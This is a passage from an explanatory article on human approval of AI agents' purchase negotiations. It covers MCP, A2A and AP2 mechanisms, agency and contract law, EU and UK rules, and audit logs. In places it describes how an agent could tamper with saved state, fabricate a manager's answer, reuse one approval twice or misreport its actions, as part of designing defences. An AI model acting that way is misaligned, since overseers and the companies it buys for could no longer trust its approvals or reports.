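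The simplest fix is to check the current limit when the deal closes. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes an agent permission system that works this way. The system evaluates the company's policy at each call, so a policy change can take effect on the next call even if the agent received its credentials days earlier.

### Three ways to stop and resume

*Human-in-the-loop patterns*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes two ways to build a pause. In the first, a saved workflow stops at an approval step, can wait there for months without keeping the agent running, and then continues from the same point. In the sample code, an expense claim waits up to seven days for an answer, with a reminder after four hours and an escalation after 24.

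The sample validates the claim before the wait and processes the saved copy afterwards, without validating it again. That may be fine for an expense claim, whose amount doesn't change. If a developer used the same order for the component purchase, the system would check the offer and the ceiling on Monday and buy on Friday without checking either again.

Cloudflare's second method is for agents that act by writing code. When the code reaches a call that needs approval, the system records the call's method and arguments and stops the run. After approval, it reruns the same code from the beginning. Calls that had already finished return their recorded results, and the approved call goes ahead.

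Reusing the recorded results keeps the language model from rewriting the action after the manager has approved it. But those results can be out of date. If the code looked up the supplier's offer before the pause, the second run will reuse the old offer. The code should therefore check the offer inside the approved call, which doesn't run until the manager has answered.

The third method treats the person as another participant in the conversation. *Advanced*, a documentation page for the AG2 agent framework, describes how this works when a remote agent needs input. The local software shows the remote agent's question to a person and continues the same turn with the reply. This suits consultation but is weaker as an approval gate, because the reply reaches the agent as ordinary text that isn't tied to a particular offer.

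If the remote agent belongs to the supplier, its question could appear directly on the manager's screen, and the manager's reply could go straight back to the supplier. A buyer using this method should therefore accept such questions only from its own agent.

### Ending the call instead of holding it open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Many systems built on earlier versions kept a connection open while a person decided. Caldeira (2026) explains in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* that this was fragile because network equipment closes idle connections, and a routine software update can shut down the server holding the paused task.

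The version of July 28, 2026 replaced this with the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*. Suppose the buyer's purchasing system offers the agent a tool for accepting offers. The steps are:

1. The agent calls the tool to accept $56.
2. The purchasing system ends the call with an "input required" result, which contains a question for the manager and a block of saved state.
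3. The agent's software puts the question to the manager.
4. It calls the tool again with the same terms, the manager's answer and an unchanged copy of the saved state.

The purchasing system doesn't have to store anything between the two calls. But the saved state passes through the agent's software, so somebody could tamper with it. The specification requires the system to protect any state that affects authorisation, for example with a cryptographic code that only the system can produce. It also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the original request in the state. With the digest, an approval for $56 fails if the second call is for $58.

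Caldeira's demonstration applies this method to an agent's request to delete data from a company's database. The saved state names the database and the script, and it expires after five minutes. If the state is invalid or expired, the system refuses the action. If a manager took four hours to answer, the expiry would have to be much longer, or the agent would have to restart the request, which would at least mean the terms were reviewed again.

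The recommended contents don't stop the agent's software from using the same approval twice before it expires. For a purchase, the system has to keep its own record of completed deals and refuse the second call.

The protected state also proves only which question the system asked. The answer comes through the agent's software, which could have fabricated it. Cloudflare notes that MCP can instead send the user to a separate page, for example to authorise a payment. If the manager answers there and the purchasing system reads the answer directly from that page, the answer never passes through the agent.

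### Pausing a task between agents

MCP covers an agent's use of tools, while A2A covers tasks that one agent, the client, asks another to carry out. Version 1.0 of A2A came out in March 2026, with a minor update in May. An A2A task can pause in two ways. "Input required" means the agent doing the work needs more information, and the client answers with a new message under the same task number. "Authorization required" means the next step is beyond that agent's authority and the client must obtain permission.

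A client that is working for another agent can pause its own task in turn, so that the request moves up the chain until it reaches a person. For example, a negotiating agent could pause and pass the $56 offer to the company's general purchasing agent, which would pass it to the manager.

A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. According to AGNTCY, the current draft forbids an agent to treat the pause itself as permission. The agent also can't assume that permission covers later messages in the same task, unless another rule allows it. Approval of $56 therefore doesn't cover $57 two messages later, but each company has to write the code that enforces this.

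AGNTCY's system can hold an agent's call until a person approves it, and it notifies that person's device. The notification shows the agent, the service it is calling and the tool it would use. For the component purchase, the manager would also need to see the price and the other terms. AGNTCY has published an example of a permission that expires and is tied to one task, one action and one resource, but it doesn't issue such permissions yet.

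An A2A message also has no standard field for the action it requests, so the receiving agent has to work that out from the content. A gate that reads messages between two agents may therefore fail to recognise an acceptance, as Albayaydh and Zhao's program sometimes did. The buyer can avoid this by placing the gate at its own tool for accepting offers, where the action has a name.

### Signed mandates for purchases

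The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties approval to exact terms more tightly than the other two standards. Its first version covered purchases made with a person present, and *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also covers purchases made while the person is away.

When the buyer is present, the merchant signs a checkout, a record of the goods and the terms. The buyer then sees it on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model. If the buyer agrees, the trusted surface signs one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment, both containing a hash of the merchant's checkout. According to AP2's *Flow Examples*, the merchant compares the purchase mandate with the current cart before taking payment. If the delivery date in the cart has changed, the two no longer match.

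If the buyer will be away, they sign "open" mandates instead, which set constraints on a deal that doesn't exist yet. The purchasing manager might authorise 1,000 units of a particular component for no more than $56 each. When the agent later finds a deal, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for the exact terms, then presents both the open and closed mandates. The merchant and the payment companies check that the deal meets the constraints. If one of them can't tell whether a constraint is met, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the final terms.

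An open mandate can become outdated before it expires. In Reid and colleagues' example, a signed $20,000 mandate would still look valid after the buyer had lowered the limit to $10,000. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, but if a negotiation takes days, the mandate has to stay valid that long. The company's payment provider could catch an outdated mandate by also checking the current limit before it releases any money.

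An agent could also try to use one open mandate for two purchases. AP2 forbids the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. But the protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the payment provider should keep its own record of which mandates have led to a purchase rather than rely on the agent to follow this rule.

These protections cover the checkout. AP2 leaves the earlier bargaining to other systems, so it can't stop an agent from revealing the buyer's limit while bargaining. Both sides must also support AP2. In UCP, a shopping standard that works with AP2, the signed mandates apply only if the business and the shopping platform both declare support for them.

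### What the other side learns

An agent using A2A doesn't see the other agent's plans or memory. It gets only a published description of that agent, a task number and the states the task passes through (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), but even these can reveal a pause.

Suppose the buyer's agent is the client and the supplier's agent is handling the task. While the buyer's manager considers an offer, the buyer's agent sends nothing, and the supplier sees only a delay. If the supplier's agent needs its own manager's approval, it can leave the task marked "working", and the buyer sees only a delay. Marking it "authorization required" would be a mistake, because that state means the buyer must obtain the permission. The buyer would also learn from an attached message such as "$55 requires approval" that the supplier's agent had reached its limit.

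With MCP, the position of the gate determines what the supplier learns before the buyer's manager approves the deal. If the supplier runs the ordering tool, the buyer's agent has to call it before the tool can ask for confirmation, and that call shows the supplier that the agent wants the deal. A gate inside the buyer's system can get the manager's answer before the supplier hears anything.

AP2 also limits what the merchant sees. The agent may reveal only the constraints needed to check the purchase. A price ceiling is safer in the payment mandate, which goes to the payment companies, than in the purchase mandate, which goes to the merchant. Even then, the merchant's own payment processor may see it.

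### Marking an offer as temporary or conditional

The other side knows from an offer's expiry date how long it can wait for its own manager to approve. If offers could also be marked "subject to approval", the buyer's agent could suggest $55 without asking first, because the supplier's acceptance would not yet conclude the deal. The supplier would still learn that the buyer might pay $55, and might charge for leaving the buyer free to refuse.

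| Standard | Expiry | "Subject to approval" |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, July 2026 | Recommended for the saved state, but the agent's software may not read it | Only if the tool's designer adds a field |
| A2A 1.0 | No standard field for offers, but an extension could add one | Also possible through an extension |
| AP2 0.2 | Recommended for open mandates; the merchant decides what its checkout contains | In effect, since the merchant can't complete a purchase without a mandate |

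Albayaydh and Zhao point out that MCP and A2A standardise how messages are exchanged but leave the content of a negotiation to the agents. An A2A extension could define an offer with an expiry and a condition, but an agent that doesn't support an optional extension should ignore it. The supplier's agent might then read a conditional offer of $55 as firm and accept it. The buyer's agent should therefore check that the supplier's published description lists the extension before relying on it, and should repeat the condition in the message itself.

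## Who answers for a deal that a person approved?

A supplier that receives an acceptance at $56 can't see whether the purchasing manager approved it. If the buyer's agent accepted without that approval, the buyer may still have to pay, because a company's internal approval rule doesn't automatically limit which agreements outsiders can enforce against it.

### When a private limit binds the other side

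Courts have long dealt with human representatives who exceed their instructions. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, representatives have actual authority to do what the person or company they represent has permitted, and whatever that reasonably requires. An employee who may pay up to $54 without asking has no actual authority to agree to $56. If the manager approves $56, the employee gains that authority and the company must honour the deal.

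Without the approval, the employee may still have apparent authority. This exists when something the company did leads the supplier to reasonably believe that the employee can make the deal. For example, the company might have given the employee the title of purchasing officer or paid for earlier orders at $57. The employee's own claim to be authorised is normally not enough. A supplier that knew about the $54 rule could not reasonably hold this belief.

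The company therefore has to tell suppliers about its approval rule to rely on it. But announcing that prices above $54 need approval would reveal the agent's limit. A safer rule is that no order of more than 500 units binds the company until a named manager confirms it. This reveals nothing about price, although the manager would also have to confirm large orders at $52 that the agent could otherwise close alone.

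A company can also adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The manager might ratify it by telling the supplier to go ahead, or by using the parts after learning how the agent bought them. The company must accept the whole deal, so it can't keep the price and reject the exclusivity clause. It must also generally know the important facts. If the agent reported two weeks' delivery and the contract provides for six, the manager's approval may not ratify the contract. The supplier could still argue that the agent had apparent authority.

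### The law treats the agent as a tool

Agency law assumes that the representative is a person or a company. When a human representative exceeds their authority and the principal isn't bound by the deal, the other side can often sue the representative for claiming authority they lacked. The other side can't sue a language model, and the law usually treats what the software does as an act of whoever uses it.

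Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's version, *Section 14*, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. According to the drafters' commentary, the intention needed to form a contract comes from how people program and use the software.

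Under the same Act, a confirmation screen can take away a person's special right to undo a mistaken order. Suppose the manager orders directly from the supplier's agent and types 10,000 units instead of 1,000. If the agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error, the manager can undo the order by reporting the error promptly and returning the goods without having benefited from them. If the agent displayed the order and asked for confirmation, the manager has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The pause gives the manager a chance to notice the extra zero, but it also makes the mistake harder to undo. The special right covers only a person's own errors, so it wouldn't help if the buyer's agent had added the zero.

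The United Nations commission on trade law, UNCITRAL (2024), has drafted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. Like the US Act, it prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because nobody reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality, and starts from the principle that those who use them in trade bear the risk of what they produce.

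An optional article softens this. The supplier can't rely on an action by the buyer's agent if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. If the agent accepts $560 a unit because of a misplaced decimal point, the supplier should realise that something is wrong. If it accepts $61, one dollar above the buyer's secret ceiling, the supplier has no reason to suspect anything and can probably hold the buyer to the price.

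### Thirteen trades that nobody reviewed

*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, shows how expensive that risk can be. The dispute was over 13 automated trades on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. B2C2, a trading company, had programmed its software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether whenever the exchange had too few orders to calculate a normal price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoins.

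In April 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of its orders. With few orders left, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2, a trader on the exchange, received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

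B2C2 won. Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible, and the court found nothing in the contract that allowed the exchange to cancel them. Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because of a mistake that B2C2 should not be allowed to exploit. The majority held that, when fixed programs make a contract, the court should consider what the people who wrote or ran them knew, up to the moment of the deal. It asked whether B2C2's programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the fallback price, and had set out to take advantage of that. The court found that this had not happened.

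The majority noted that the traders could have bargained for a right to review or confirm the trades but had not, and refused to add "another last look" for them. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have allowed the trades to be undone because B2C2 recognised the error as soon as a person looked at the results, and the error was still easy to correct.

The programs in that case always gave the same output for the same input. A language model can produce an offer its developers never planned, which makes it harder to decide whose knowledge counts. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines this problem for contracts made with no person involved at the time.

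Human approval makes it easier to decide who answers for a deal, sometimes to the approving side's disadvantage. Suppose the supplier's agent offers the components at $5.60 instead of $56. If the buyer's manager spots the misplaced decimal point and approves the order anyway, the supplier can argue that the buyer knew about the mistake, which under Singapore law can make the contract void. Without a reviewer, the supplier would have to show what the people who programmed or ran the buyer's agent knew.

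### An offer "subject to approval"

One sentence in an offer can reserve the right to review that the traders in the Quoine case lacked. The table shows the usual results for the component purchase, although courts look at the exact words and what the parties do afterwards.

| What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The buyer's agent offers $56 without approval, and the supplier accepts | A binding contract, if the supplier had no reason to doubt the agent's authority |
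| The agent offers $56 "subject to our purchasing manager's written approval", and the supplier accepts | No binding contract yet, so the manager can refuse and the supplier can withdraw |
| The supplier then delivers early, and the factory uses the parts | Possibly a contract by conduct, even without written approval |
| The agent accepts the supplier's firm offer of $56 and mentions approval an hour later | A binding contract, because the condition came too late |

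"Subject to approval" can be ambiguous. The supplier might think the deal is already binding and that the manager may reject it only for a good reason. A clearer version is "Neither side is bound until our purchasing manager confirms in writing."

The agent must also be unable to send that confirmation itself. If it can write "approved" from the company's usual address, the supplier may reasonably believe it. Under the UNCITRAL model law, companies that trade regularly can agree in advance on how to attribute messages, for example that an acceptance counts as the buyer's only if it carries the manager's digital signature. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026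 draft.

### Does the law require a human in the loop?

Contract law lets companies leave people out of a negotiation. Other laws can require human oversight, but few of them apply to ordinary purchasing.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under amendments the EU published in July 2026, these requirements apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

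According to *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the first of these dates applies only to systems used for purposes listed under eight areas, including employment, education and essential services. Negotiating the price of components is not one of those purposes. An agent that sets life or health insurance prices for individuals would come closer to qualifying, because the EU AI Act lists risk assessment and pricing for those products. An agent that negotiates pay with job candidates could fall under employment, depending on what it decides.

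Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

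This protects people who are subject to a decision, so the company selling the components can't invoke it. A patient might be able to invoke it if their hospital uses an agent to refuse a $3,000 reduction. A customer who fails to get $5 off an internet bill would have a much weaker case.

A person's approval doesn't take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR if it is only a formality. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A hospital employee's approval may therefore not count as human involvement if the employee confirms every refusal an agent recommends.

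March 2026 guidance from the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer authority, is closer to everyday bargaining. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Breaking consumer law can lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA wants a person to check actively that the agent is making correct decisions. For refunds, someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers, but a person doesn't have to approve each refund.

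That guidance is for businesses that deal with consumers, and it doesn't settle who bears the loss when a shopper's own agent buys the wrong thing. According to the law firm Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*, the CMA's starting point is that consumer law applies whether or not a human makes the decision. The shopper may therefore keep any right to withdraw from the purchase, but otherwise depends on ordinary contract law and the agent supplier's terms.

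### Responsibility or a place to put the blame?

The argument for using approval to assign responsibility is that it ties the decision to a named person. Without it, the manager can blame the model, the model's developer can blame the prompt, and the person who wrote the prompt can blame the supplier. Reviewers also have a reason to read the deal if they know their name will be on it.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the opposite danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, even though that person had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly the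 aircraft in a confusing situation. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although years of automated flying had given them little practice for such a situation.

When a reviewer in a purchasing department approves a deal, the supplier's claim is normally against the buyer's company, so the reviewer mostly answers to their employer and risks a reprimand or losing their job. A consumer who approves their own agent's purchase is more exposed, because the money at risk is their own and their approval makes it harder to argue that the purchase was unauthorised.

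Suppose a reviewer has six minutes for each deal, or 80 deals in an eight-hour day. Six minutes is long enough to compare the price with another quote and check the connector against the specification. If the screen plainly shows the wrong connector, it is fair to ask the reviewer why they approved it. But a company that asks for 80 decisions a day should expect some misses, since reviewers overlook many faults under much lighter workloads.

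The same reviewer can't answer for the whole contract. At 250 words a minute, six minutes is enough to read 1,500 words, or about three pages. If the problem is a liability clause on page 20, whoever set the time limit had more control over the outcome than the reviewer did.

The reviewer would miss other faults even with an hour to spare. The agent may have revealed the $60 ceiling in round 2 while the screen shows only the final price, or the screen may show two weeks' delivery when the contract specifies six. Blaming the reviewer for either would be a clear example of Elish's crumple zone. Some causes may also lie outside the buyer's company. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach, and the buyer's reviewer cannot inspect the supplier's agent.

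A reviewer also needs to be able to refuse. Suppose every refusal requires a form that takes 20 minutes. Five refusals in a day take 100 minutes and cut the average time for each of the 80 deals from 6 minutes to 4.75. Conscientious reviewers then have less time to catch other faults, and they could avoid the delay by approving everything. If the company also measures reviewers by the number of deals they complete, it gives them a reason to approve bad ones.

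A reviewer who had six minutes can therefore fairly be held responsible for a few visible terms. The people who chose the workload, designed the screen and set the agent's mandate are responsible for the rest. Approval lets the company divide responsibility this way only if the company records more than the reviewer's name.

### What a log must show

An entry that reads "approved, 14:32" identifies someone to blame but doesn't show that they made an informed decision. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't cover the component purchase, but its requirements suggest checking whether the reviewer could understand the deal, notice a problem and stop it.

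| What to record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the screen, including warnings and anything hidden behind a link | Whether the reviewer could see the fault |
| The full contract and the agents' messages | Whether the screen was accurate, and whether the damage came before the approval |
| When the request arrived, when the reviewer opened and answered it, and how many others were waiting | How much time the reviewer really had |
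| The reviewer's training and their power to refuse or change the deal | Whether the reviewer was able to make the decision |
| What happened after earlier refusals | Whether managers overruled or penalised people who said no |
| Questions, changes and reasons from the reviewer | Whether the reviewer engaged with the terms |
| Results on planted bad deals | Whether this reviewer's approvals usually mean much |

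None of these is conclusive alone. A screen that was open for six minutes may have been open while the reviewer was doing something else. Required written reasons can also become a formality, for example if all 80 entries read "terms acceptable". A question about the missing safety certificate is better evidence, because it shows that the reviewer noticed something specific.

The agent should not be able to write or edit these records, since agents sometimes misreport what they have done. The reviewer should be able to get a copy. Otherwise, the company could produce the approval to blame the reviewer and leave out the 40 other requests in the queue.

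Some of the necessary information may belong to the agent's supplier. UNCITRAL says disclosure laws might cover operation logs, but that these may be unavailable when an outside company provides the system. A buyer should therefore secure access to the logs in its contract with that company before the agent starts negotiating.

A detailed log can also help the other side in a dispute. In the Quoine case, Mance relied on an email that B2C2 wrote after seeing the trades the next morning, which referred to a "major Quoine database breakdown". If the buyer's log shows that the manager recognised $5.60 as a misplaced decimal point and approved the order anyway, the supplier could use it to argue that the buyer knew about the mistake.
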